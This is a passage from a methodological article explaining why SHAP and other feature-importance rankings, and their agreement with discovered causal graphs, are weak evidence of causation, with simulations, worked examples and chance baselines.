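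We can add a column for A, a real cause of s, to the example. The formula x1 − x2 already predicts s perfectly, so a model that uses it can leave out A. If s and d both have variance 1, marginal SHAP ranks an effect of the outcome (x1) first with a score of 1.13, pure noise (x2) second with 0.80, and the only cause (A) last with 0.

*Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) reports a simulation that generated 10,000 rows of nine variables from known linear equations and trained models to predict one of them, Y. The feature of interest, X, has a total effect of 2 on Y through a mediator, and its correlation with Y is 0.92. Another feature, H, is an effect of Y, computed as half of Y plus a little noise, and its correlation with Y rounds to 1.00. A random forest's impurity importance and SHAP values both put nearly all the weight on H, which made X look unimportant.

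Vowels then removed different variables and refitted the models. The neural network's SHAP values changed roughly as expected from the graph, but the random forest's were harder to predict, even knowing the graph. In a comparison dataset where eight independent variables had equal causal effects on Y, every method scored them about equally. Flexible models and SHAP can therefore give the right answer when the features are unrelated.

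An effect as strong as H is easy to spot, because near-perfect prediction of an outcome such as a disease should raise suspicion. Weaker effects, such as a symptom or a change of medication that follows an undiagnosed illness, are harder to notice. The analyst has to find out when each value arose and remove every feature that the outcome could already have influenced. Refitting without H would not reveal the problem by itself, because removing a cause also lowers accuracy.

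### Several failures in one table

Applied tables tend to contain several of these structures at once. One example is the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, in which the discount, ad spend and bugs reported ranked highest. The model had eight recorded features, but the table left out two other variables that influenced renewal: how much the customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer had faced. The article includes the code that generated the data, so we can trace the source of each error.

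| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Hidden need reduces discounts and increases renewals |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | It summarises two recorded causes |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Hidden need increases both reports and renewals |
| Sales calls | Positive, mostly indirect | Positive but too small | Interactions receive much of the credit |
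| Economy | Positive | About right | It is independent of everything else that matters |

The discount's sign is wrong because the confounder, customer need, affects renewal much more than the discount does. In the code, raising a customer's need by about one standard deviation adds 1.26 to the log odds of renewal (the logarithm of the ratio of renewals to cancellations), while raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds only 0.175.

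Each bug a customer faces reduces the log odds of renewal by 0.0175, and reporting it has no effect on renewal. The SHAP plot still links more bug reports to a higher predicted chance of renewal, because customers who need the product more are more likely to renew. They also use it more, so they find more bugs, and they report more of the bugs they find. Reading the plot causally would wrongly suggest that adding bugs increases renewals.

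Ad spend is a proxy, like S in Ma and Tourani's example. The company spends on each customer roughly in proportion to monthly usage, and spends more on those who upgraded recently. Usage and upgrades both affect renewal, and both are in the table, so an ideal model would not need ad spend, but the boosted trees used it. Dillon and colleagues explain that methods of this kind favour simple models, and one column that summarises two causes allows a simpler model than the causes themselves. Marginal SHAP would not correct this, since the fitted model does rely on ad spend.

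Sales calls cause renewals, but their importance comes out too low. Each call adds about 0.27 to the log odds of renewal, of which only 0.035 is direct. About 0.105 comes through the customer's other interactions with the company, which are a separate feature, and most of the rest comes through the customer's increased need for the product. When Dillon and colleagues refitted the model with sales calls as its only feature, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

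The code draws the economy feature at random, independently of every other variable. Moving from the worst economy to the best adds 0.7 to the log odds, and a feature ranking can't attribute that effect to another column or another column's effect to the economy.

To look for such problems, Dillon and colleagues use a version of the SHAP bar chart that groups features by how much their information about the outcome overlaps. The chart groups ad spend with usage and last upgrade early, which is a good reason to distrust ad spend's rank. The economy joins the other features only at the last step. But the discount and bug reports also look fairly independent of the other recorded features, because the variable that confounds them is missing from the table. The chart therefore can't distinguish a feature whose SHAP values are right from one whose SHAP values have the wrong sign. The missing confounder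 is also why double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects, corrects the result for ad spend but not for the discount.

### How common these failures are

Ma and Tourani describe their two theorems as possibility results. A single example is enough to prove that a non-cause can outrank a cause, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and they leave that question open.

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features each, without tuning them to produce a particular error, and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added a second feature to the regression. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, the coefficient usually changed a lot. However, the graphs were dense, with arrows between 80% of variable pairs, and sparser graphs would contain fewer colliders.

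*Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* used simulated life histories. When the outcome depended on two kinds of event happening in the same year, the SHAP values for individual people made that dependence fairly easy to see, although some models also gave importance to irrelevant events. For other patterns, the SHAP values bore little resemblance to the mechanism that had generated the data.

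Comparisons on real data are harder to interpret because the true effects are unknown. *Mechanism-informed machine learning for interpretable drug release prediction and virtual formulation intervention*, a study of long-acting injections, compared three ways of scoring the importance of formulation variables. SHAP scores correlated at 0.761 with scores based on plain association, but at only 0.021 with the estimated effects of changing each variable. We would expect this if SHAP mostly reflected association. However, no experiments confirmed the estimated effects, which came from a causal structure the researchers had specified, so errors in that structure could also have produced the disagreement.

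## Measuring agreement between the graph and the rankings

Papers that use a feature ranking as validation often say only that the graph and the ranking "align", because some of the same variables appear in both. This alignment is easy to quantify, but the result can vary widely with the method used, even for the same graph and ranking. The analyst should therefore choose the method before computing the ranking and record it next to the list of claims from the graph.

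### What to compare with what

A ranking can agree with the graph's direct causes, with all the outcome's ancestors (every variable that has a chain of arrows leading to the outcome), or with the order of the total effects. In Zheng and Raskutti's chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, Shapley values rank X3 first, X2 second and X1 third. If we add four columns of pure noise to this example, the top feature is the only direct cause and the top three are exactly the ancestors, so a paper could report perfect agreement with either. But the ranking does not match the total effects, because X1, X2 and X3 have equal total effects on Y.

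The importance score should suit the claim. In the chain, leave-one-out importance is zero for X1 and X2. Those zeros are correct if the claim is about direct causes, but they would count as two misses if the analyst compared them with the list of ancestors.

The discovery algorithm also limits how agreement can be measured. PC and FCI return arrows without strengths, so the analyst can check only whether the causes named in the graph appear near the top of the ranking. NOTEARS and LiNGAM attach a weight to each arrow, so the analyst can order the causes by weight and compare that order with the ranking. However, each weight applies to a single arrow and leaves out any effect that runs through other variables.

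### Measures of overlap and order

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about when they consider two explanations of the same prediction to disagree. All but one said that raw importance values from different methods are not comparable. The six measures based on the interviews therefore use only which features are in the top k, their order and their signs. They can also compare a graph with a ranking, even though arrow weights and SHAP values have different units.

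Suppose a graph ranks seven features by strength as A, B, C, D, E, F, G, and SHAP ranks them as B, A, D, C, E, G, F.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | Features in both top threes, divided by 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Jaccard similarity | Features in both top threes, divided by features in either | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | Top-3 features in the same position in both, divided by 3 | 0/3 = 0 |
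| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order in both, divided by all pairs | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks | 0.89 |

A paper could describe these two lists as strongly correlated or as not agreeing on a single one of the top three positions.

Top-k overlap is the best fit for a graph that shows only which features are causes, with k equal to the number of causes. Spearman correlation suits a graph with weights, but it counts a swap between the last two features as heavily as a swap between the first two, and the order at the bottom of a ranking is often noise. If the graph gives the sign of an effect, the analyst should also compute sign agreement, which counts a shared top feature only if it has the same sign in both lists. This check would catch the reversed sign of BMI in Martin and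 Haufe's simulation.

### The chance baseline

If a graph identifies three of seven features as causes, a random ranking has a 1 in 35 chance of putting the same three at the top, because there are 35 ways to choose three features from seven. Partial matches are much more likely.

| Named causes in the top three | Probability for a random ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4/35 = 11% |
| 1 | 18/35 = 51% |
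| 2 | 12/35 = 34% |
| 3 | 1/35 = 3% |

A random ranking therefore gets at least two out of three 37% of the time. These probabilities follow the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, uses the same distribution to find how well a random graph would score against the true one. In her example, the true graph has five variables and eight edges, and she drew 1,000 random graphs with seven edges each. When edge direction was ignored, the median random graph had a precision of 0.86 (six of its seven edges were real) and a recall of 0.75 (it found six of the eight real edges). These scores are high because eight of the ten possible edges exist in the true graph. Petersen warns against reporting such scores without the scores that random guessing would achieve.

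The warning applies equally to feature rankings. One dataset that Krishna and colleagues used has seven features, and they compared the top five. Two sets of five from seven must share at least three features, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. For Spearman correlations, the number of features matters most. With seven features, two random rankings have a correlation of 0.71 or more about 4% of the time.

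### Comparisons that are harder to pass

Better-than-chance agreement is weak evidence for the graph's causal claims, because a graph and a ranking learned from the same table are expected to be related. Suppose three of the seven features are symptoms of a disease, the other four are noise, and the analyst has made the disease a sink. As in the glucose example, the graph then shows the symptoms as causes, and an accurate classifier ranks them at the top. This perfect match has a 1 in 35 probability of occurring by chance, even though none of the features causes the disease.

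Two other comparisons would have revealed the problem. One is with a ranking of the features by the strength of their correlation with the outcome. In this example, that ranking also puts the three symptoms first, so the classifier and its SHAP values have added nothing. If a model's ranking matches the graph no better than plain correlation does, the match shows only that the graph's arrows join strongly associated variables.

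If the graph has arrows out of the outcome, the analyst can also measure how well the ranking agrees with the strengths of those arrows. A ranking that reflects what causes the outcome should agree better with the strengths of the arrows into the outcome than with those of the arrows out of it. If the outcome has no outgoing arrows, the analyst can instead add a variable known to be an effect, such as a treatment that doctors prescribe only after diagnosis, and see how high it ranks.

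### The heart-failure study

Hou and colleagues report the figures needed for both comparisons. They used the records of 7,333 patients from All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Of these patients, 4,799 had heart failure and 2,534 had no cardiovascular disease.

The two discovery algorithms, DirectLiNGAM and the neural-network version of NOTEARS (NOTEARS-MLP), expect continuous variables, but the diagnosis is binary. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the diagnosis from the 33 clinical variables, stopped training at 90% accuracy, and dropped the patients it had misclassified. For the remaining patients, they replaced the diagnosis with the network's score between 0 and 1, then learned both graphs from the scores and the clinical variables. They also trained boosted trees and a logistic regression on the same patients, and used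 these models' own importance scores rather than SHAP values.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each ranking and the arrow strengths in each graph. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

| Ranking | NOTEARS-MLP: 12 causes | NOTEARS-MLP: 11 effects | DirectLiNGAM: 9 causes | DirectLiNGAM: 17 effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree importance | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63* | 0.73 |
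| Logistic regression importance | 0.82 | 0.61* | 0.55* | 0.69 |
| Plain correlation with the score | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Boosted-tree importance agreed with the effects as well as it did with the twelve causes, so reporting only the 0.89 for the causes would overstate how strongly it validates them. Plain correlation reached 0.82 for the same causes in the NOTEARS-MLP graph, and a gap of 0.07 is small for twelve variables. For the causes in the DirectLiNGAM graph, plain correlation did much better than boosted-tree importance, at 0.90 against 0.63. The three strongest causes in the NOTEARS-MLP graph were age, weight and the variation in red blood cell size. Boosted-tree importance and plain correlation both had blood glucose in their top three instead of weight.

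Each of these correlations compares the order of variables *within* the causes or *within* the effects, so it does not show whether causes rank above effects, which also matters for validation. From the figures that Hou and colleagues publish, we can see that the twelve variables most correlated with the score include only five of the graph's twelve causes. Twelve variables drawn at random from the 33 would include 4.4 on average. A ranking can therefore correlate at 0.82 with the strengths of the causes and still identify the causes hardly better than chance.

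Nine of the 22 variables that appear in both graphs are causes in one and effects in the other. One is age, which DirectLiNGAM makes the strongest effect of heart failure. Boosted-tree importance ranks age first among the causes in one graph and among the effects in the other.

Some of the agreement was built into the study's design. The graphs describe the neural network's score, which the network computed from the same 33 variables, and the boosted trees were trained only on patients whose diagnosis that network had predicted correctly. Excluding the other patients removed the cases in which the variables suggested the wrong diagnosis, so the graphs and the trees were both fitted to a cleaner relationship than exists among all patients. A separate problem is that the score cannot change the blood tests it is computed from, so an arrow from the score to a variable makes sense only if the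 score is a faithful substitute for the disease. The published figures do not show how much lower the correlations would have been with the actual diagnoses and all the patients.

Hou and colleagues read their results more favourably, but do not treat them as validation of the causes. They accept that importance cannot distinguish causes from effects, but suggest that boosted-tree importance can serve as a proxy for both. They prefer the NOTEARS-MLP graph because medical knowledge supports age as a cause, not because it agrees better with the importance ranking. This is the right kind of reason, since it comes from outside the table. Their conclusion that correlated variables are rarely effects is harder to accept. They base it on the lower correlation of 0.65 within the effects, but six of the ten variables most correlated with the score are effects in the graph they prefer.

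### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Retraining the same kind of model on the same table can change the feature ranking and therefore the measured agreement. The comparison so far has treated the ranking as fixed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that a ranking of correlated features cannot be *faithful*, *stable* and *complete* at once. A faithful ranking matches the scores of the model it describes, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one orders every pair of features. Suppose one trained model scores a tumour's perimeter above its area and another does the reverse. A ranking that always puts perimeter first is unfaithful to the second model, one that follows each model is unstable, and one that ties the two features is incomplete.

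If two highly correlated features are equally useful, random variation in training determines which one the model relies on, so they swap places in the ranking in about half of retrainings. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 boosted-tree models, their order differed in 48% of comparisons.

Correlation alone does not make two features swap places in the ranking. Mean area and the mean number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 in the same dataset, but they swapped only 2% of the time because one mattered more. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never swapped, since age contributed about three times as much.

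To see how common the problem is, the same paper trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. It called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Part of that difference is expected, because one unstable pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, and datasets with more features have many more pairs. The ranking of the top three features may still be perfectly stable in an unstable dataset.

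The companion paper *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) explains why boosted trees are prone to this. Each new tree fits the errors left by the previous trees. If the first tree splits on perimeter, it removes part of the signal that perimeter and area share, and the remaining errors slightly favour perimeter again. Over many trees, this slight advantage grows into a large difference in SHAP values. In a simulation with five equally important correlated features, the top feature's share of the group's importance kept growing as the researchers added trees to a single model, so training a bigger model is the wrong remedy. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the results.

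Two near-identical features that swap ranks between runs can change the reported agreement by themselves. If the features taken from the graph include perimeter but not area, and the two compete for third place in the ranking, the top-3 overlap is either 3/3 or 2/3 depending on the random seed. A researcher who tries a few seeds and reports the best result could therefore report a perfect match that occurred by chance. The discovery algorithm may also select either feature, so the graph may change as well.

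### Repeating the comparison and reporting ties

The analyst should repeat the comparison on resampled rows, learning both the graph and the ranking each time, and report the spread of the agreement as well as its average. Changing only the random seed can miss instability in the rankings. Boosted trees that use every row and column at each step are deterministic, so *The Attribution Impossibility* found identical rankings under all 50 seeds. Training on different 80% subsamples of the rows made the rankings unstable again. The rows used to compute SHAP values should stay the same, because changing them along with the seed raised the share of unstable pairs in the breast cancer data from 23% to 37%.

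For deciding which pairs of features have a reliable order, the paper proposes a test that needs only five models. For each model, the analyst subtracts one feature's mean absolute SHAP value from the other's, then computes

Z = |mean difference| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the order is unresolved. Suppose the five differences are 0.10, −0.04, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.03 and their standard deviation is 0.058, so Z is 1.15 and the features count as tied.

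The threshold of 1.96 assumes a large sample, so it is too lenient for five models, for which the usual t-test would require 2.78. Passing the test also supports only the average order, not the order in any single model. With five models and Z exactly at 1.96, the paper's formula implies that about 19% of retrained models would still reverse the pair, although the paper puts the figure at 2.5% or less.

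For pairs that fail the test, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores over at least 25 independently trained models. In a German credit dataset, this reduced the reversals for one pair of features from 40% to zero. They also tested a more elaborate version, which varies the models' settings and selects a diverse subset of them. On the breast cancer data, it raised a stability score from 0.376 to 0.925, where 1 means that repeated runs give the same ranking. Averaging over seeds alone reached about 0.86, so most of the gain came from using independent models.

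Averaging over 25 models does not always give a stable ranking. Largest perimeter and largest area still swapped order in 29.8% of comparisons between 25-model averages. The rate was zero for averages of 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, so those averages were probably all the same. According to a formula in the paper, keeping reversals below 5% requires 2.71·s²/(mean difference)² models, which is about 120 for this pair and 11 for the invented example above.

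Averaged scores almost never tie exactly either, so the analyst should apply the test to the larger set of models too and report any pair that still fails as tied. In a Spearman correlation, tied features share the average of their ranks. In a top-k overlap, a tie across the cut-off gives a range, such as "two or three of the three named causes". The analyst can also report a tied group's total importance, which is usually much more stable than the scores of its members. *The Attribution Impossibility* suggests describing such features as interchangeable and stating how often their order reverses.

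### Noise from the SHAP calculation

SHAP values can vary from run to run even for a single trained model, because the general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate them by sampling. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case fixed and repeated the calculation five times, using a fresh sample of 100 rows each time to fill in the absent features. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with ten features, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. The SHAP values barely moved, but several were so close together that small changes reordered them. A check on the size of the changes would have missed this reordering.

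These figures concern explanations of single cases, whereas a feature ranking averages over many cases, which cancels much of the noise. When *The Attribution Impossibility* recalculated the rankings for one neural network with different samples of 50 background rows, 11% of feature pairs were unstable; with 200 rows, 4% were. Retraining the network made 87% of pairs unstable. For a global ranking, an analyst with limited computing time should therefore spend most of it on training more models.

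Hwang and colleagues also tested a popular method for stabilizing the calculation, which replaces the background rows with a few cluster averages. The runs then agreed with one another much more, but on the credit data their top three features often differed from those from the full set of background rows. Averaged rows define a slightly different value function, so the results can be wrong even when they are stable.

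### When attribution methods disagree

Two methods may each produce a stable ranking and still disagree. Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including a sampling version of SHAP, to a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 said they often encountered such disagreements. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

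Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. Ewald and colleagues describe a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Permutation importance and leave-one-out importance share four of their top six features, including temperature and season, but put them in different orders. Averaging the two rankings would mix different kinds of association. The analyst should choose the score that matches the claim and report the other separately.

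A model can also be trained to make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the measures from Krishna and colleagues and makes consensus between explanations a training goal. Two methods that agree about a model trained this way do not provide separate evidence about the data.

The variety of methods gives researchers many chances to find a match. If a random ranking has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the graph's three causes, the chance that at least one of five independent random rankings does so is 13.5%. Real rankings from the same table are neither random nor independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, researchers who report one matching ranking should say how many others they computed.

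## Deciding what agreement is worth

Suppose a match has passed the checks so far, meaning that the analyst chose the measure in advance, the ranking is stable, and chance cannot explain the overlap. The match still supports a causal claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the match by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

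Much depends on the second probability. Suppose an analyst gives the arrow X → T a probability of 0.30 before looking at any ranking, and expects a real cause to rank high 80% of the time.

| How often false claims pass the check | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8/0.6 = 1.3 | 0.24/(0.24 + 0.42) = 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.8/0.1 = 8 | 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07) = 0.77 |

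A paper which argues only that real causes tend to rank high has supplied the 0.8, which is the same in both rows.

### Why false arrows usually pass

The discovery algorithm drew the arrow because X and T stayed associated in the table, and the ranking scores features by their association with T in the same table. Whether X causes T, T causes X or a confounder affects both, the association will usually raise X in the ranking too.

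Imagine 300 arrows that discovery algorithms have drawn into various outcomes, of which 90 are correct. These numbers are also invented.

| Why the algorithm drew the arrow | Arrows | Arrows whose feature also ranks high |
|---|---|---|
| X causes T | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| A confounder acts on both, or T causes X | 140 | 112 (80%) |
| Chance, or a faulty test | 70 | 14 (20%) |

Of the 210 false arrows, 126 pass (the 60% in the first calculation). Of the 198 arrows that pass, 72 (36%) are correct. The ranking removes flukes quite well, but it removes confounded and reversed arrows no more often than correct ones.

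### Three methods, one false cause

In Ma and Tourani's proxy example, three causes A, B and C act on both the outcome T and a bystander S. Suppose now that nobody recorded any of the three. The table contains only S, T and one genuine cause of T, which we can call D:

T = A + B + C + D + noise

S = A + B + C + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variance 4. If T is blood pressure and S is how old a person's skin looks, D might be salt intake.

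The PC algorithm finds that S and D are independent and that each stays associated with T whatever other variables PC conditions on. T must then be a collider, so PC returns S → T ← D. The arrow directions follow from these results and PC's assumption that there are no hidden common causes, so the analyst did not have to require T to be a sink.

The best prediction of T is 0.75·S + D. The mean absolute SHAP value, marginal or conditional, is 2.39 for S and 1.60 for D. In a regression, S alone explains 45% of the variance of T and D alone explains 20%, so a decision tree splits on S first. The graph, the SHAP ranking and the tree all wrongly identify S as a cause of T, and both rankings place it above D, the real cause.

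Compare this with a world in which S really does cause T:

T = 0.75·S + D + noise,

where the noise has variance 7. Every variance and covariance is the same as before, and for Gaussian variables with equal means that makes the two worlds' data indistinguishable. The three methods would therefore agree exactly as often in either world. The likelihood ratio is 1, and a claim that started at 0.30 stays at 0.30 however many rows the analyst collects. But raising S by one unit raises T by 0.75 in the second world and by nothing in the first.

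FCI would have returned S o→ T, which allows for a hidden common cause of S and T. A top ranking for S does not justify replacing the circle with a tail.

### What agreement can catch

The case for agreement is much better when the claim is only that a feature and the outcome are adjacent. PC often uses a test based on partial correlation, which detects only linear association. Let Z be how far an office's temperature is above or below a comfortable level, X the number of complaints from staff, and T the energy bill. Offices that are too hot or too cold have more complaints and bigger bills:

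X = Z² + noise

T = Z² + noise

If Z and the noise terms are standard Gaussian, Z has zero correlation with both X and T, so the test deletes both real edges. X and T have a correlation of 0.67, and adjusting linearly for Z doesn't change it, so the test keeps the false edge and the graph is wrong about all three pairs. A flexible model would predict the bill (T) from Z and give complaints (X) a leave-one-out importance near zero. This mismatch with the graph would give the analyst a reason to recheck the test. If predicting the bill had also required complaints, the analyst could have set aside the explanation that the edge comes only from X and T's shared dependence on Z.

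Comparing the graph with the ranking can also expose coding errors. If the discovery script shifts a column by one row, the variable loses its edges, while a model trained by a separate script still ranks it high. This works only for errors in one of the two scripts, because a mistake in the cleaned file that both load will affect both the graph and the ranking.

*The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) makes a stronger claim, that rankings can be a first step towards finding part of the causal structure. It compares ordinary random forests with forests of conditional inference trees. If the random forests pick out a variable that the conditional inference forests reject, the paper interprets that variable as an indirect cause. It adds that an analyst must judge whether each link is plausible. Much depends on that judgement, because a proxy such as S can show the same pattern without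 causing anything, even when the table includes A, B and C.

### Methods that share their errors

Philosophers of science call it a *robustness argument* when someone infers that a hypothesis is probably true because several kinds of evidence support it. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) explains when such an argument is sound. The likelihood ratios of two findings multiply if the findings are independent given that the hypothesis is true, and also given that it is false.

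Suppose a real cause tops the SHAP ranking with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.4, and that the decision tree's ranking has the same probabilities. If the two rankings were independent given whether the cause is real, seeing it top both would multiply the odds that it is real by four, raising a probability of 0.30 to 0.63. If the tree always follows the SHAP ranking because both reflect the same associations, the tree adds no evidence and the probability rises only to 0.46.

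Stegenga and Menon discuss the mesosome, a structure that microscopists saw in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s using electron and light microscopes. Later researchers purified it and tested it chemically. Most scientists now think it was an artefact. The evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, although it had seemed varied. Stegenga and Menon call this shared technique an inferential bottleneck. When a graph and a ranking come from one table, the bottleneck is the table, including the choice of which variables to record.

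A hypothesis can be true even when all the evidence for it depends on one shared source. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six used the same purified extract, which might have contained up to 5% undetected protein. The objection was fair, but the hypothesis turned out to be right.

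Using methods with different principles is not enough either. In one of Stegenga and Menon's invented examples, half the suspects in a murder come from the town of La Jolla. Of these suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, against 40% for each trait among the others. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40% of the others. A blond hair or a drop of type A blood alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla, but the two together lower it from 0.50 to 0.33. The analyst has to ask how likely all the findings are together under each hypothesis.

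The idea that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly has had mixed results in formal work. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier, 2019) concludes that it is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) found that the idea holds up better if an unreliable source is systematically biased than if it gives random answers. The case of systematic bias is more relevant here, because an unmeasured confounder pushes the graph and the ranking in the same direction every time.

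In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) define triangulation as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. They consider it most convincing when the biases would push the results in opposite directions. At the subscription company, sales staff offered discounts to customers who were losing interest, which made discounts look harmful. Suppose another branch gives discounts to its keenest customers, which would make discounts look helpful. If customers with discounts renew more often than those without in both branches, customers' interest cannot explain the result in the first branch.

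*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends that researchers choose their approaches in advance, which may differ in method, population or measurement. A graph and a SHAP ranking from the same table use different methods but share a population and measurements, and the same confounders can bias both.

*Triangulating evidence for cardiometabolic Index*, a 2026 study of cardiovascular risk, uses "triangulation" more loosely. The study selected seven predictors with lasso regression, trained a random forest on them, and ranked them with SHAP, which placed the index third. It calls this machine-learning triangulation, although each step took its input from the one before. It had also left out triglycerides and another blood-fat measure because they overlapped with the index, which probably improved the index's rank. The study does warn that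 SHAP gives no causal ordering.

Researchers can rarely check agreement between methods against the results of real interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) could do so in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* because they studied GPT-2, a small language model whose internal activity they could change directly. They split part of that activity into features and trained a small neural network to predict from 116 of them whether a film review was positive. They ranked the features with SHAP and two other attribution methods, then increased each feature in GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's output between "wonderful" and "awful".

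The three rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. Part of this gap is because the rankings explained the small network, while the interventions acted on the language model. A study that explains a classifier and then draws conclusions about patients has the same kind of mismatch.

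### When agreement does bear on causes

For a match to count in favour of X → T as a causal claim, and not just as an adjacency, something has to make confounded and reversed arrows rare. Four conditions together do this:

- *Timing.* Every feature took its value before the outcome occurred.
- *Confounding.* The table includes the common causes of X and T, or an experimenter assigned X at random.
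- *No effects or colliders among the features.* Timing rules out effects of the outcome. It does not rule out every collider, because an early feature can still be one if a hidden variable links it to X and another links it to T.
- *Independent variation.* X varies independently of the other features, so that the model cannot give its credit to them or theirs to it.

In the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, the regional economy feature met all four conditions, and its SHAP values were about right. They note that features of interest rarely vary this independently without an experiment, and they advise against using SHAP to estimate causal effects unless an experiment produced the variation in the features.

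Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for another feature when the analyst is unsure whether to include it. They argue that leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that don't exist, while including a feature unnecessarily tends to hide or split real ones. This advice is reasonable for features that precede X, but it fails for colliders such as the glucose reading, which made breakfast look protective against diabetes when it was included.

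An analyst can check only independent variation from the data, and only against the recorded features. The other conditions depend on dates, subject knowledge or the design of the study, and they provide most of the support for a causal conclusion. Suppose the analyst can use them to exclude the 140 confounded and reversed arrows from the table of 300. The share of correct arrows rises from 30% to 56% before anyone computes a ranking. Keeping only the arrows that match the ranking then raises the share to 84% (72 of 86), because the only false arrows left are flukes. At that stage, a match shows that the association is real, which a test on fresh rows could also show.

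### How often rankings find known causes

Simulations give some idea of how much the conditions matter. For the master's thesis *Looking at Explainable AI Methods Through The Lens of Causality*, Ashrafi Asli (2023) generated more than 500 datasets of 10,000 rows each from linear equations and trained neural networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The table compares the SHAP rankings with the true order of the causes. Kendall's τ is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column averages 1 divided by the strongest cause's SHAP rank, so it is 1 if SHAP always ranks that cause first.

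| Structure | Kendall's τ | Average of 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| Independent direct causes | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Confounded treatment, stronger than its confounders | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Confounded treatment, about as strong | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Confounded treatment, weaker | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| One cause and several effects of the outcome | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| A cause that acts through other features | −0.02 | 0.33 |

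With all the confounders in the table, SHAP nearly always ranked the treatment first, because the treatment's value was computed from the confounders and so summarised them. This ranking was right only when the treatment really was the strongest cause. In one dataset whose features included effects of the outcome, the only real cause received 0.7% of the total importance and one of the effects received 52%.

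Better prediction did not improve the rankings. The three sizes of network averaged 94%, 97% and 98% accuracy, but their rankings were almost the same. Even in the easiest setting, SHAP ranked the weakest of three independent causes first in one dataset.

Vannucci, Siciliano and Saltelli (2024), in *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests*, counted how often a direct cause ranked first, using 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 rows for each of three graphs. They tested importance scores for trees and forests, not SHAP. The Sobol-MDA score measures how much accuracy a forest loses without a given feature. The random-guess column, added here for comparison, gives the share of features that are direct causes.

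| Graph | Random guess | Single tree | Forest, permutation | Forest, conditional permutation | Sobol-MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One upstream cause acts through three direct causes | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.526 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Two direct causes, two upstream causes, one non-cause | 0.40 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 1 | 1 |
| Two direct causes, one upstream cause, one effect of the outcome | 0.50 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

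On the first graph, the single tree and the ordinary forest did worse than guessing. The tree chose an upstream variable, which was still a cause and had the largest total effect. Raising it by one unit raises the outcome by 27, compared with 3 for each direct cause. The two conditional scores recovered the direct causes well on the first two graphs.

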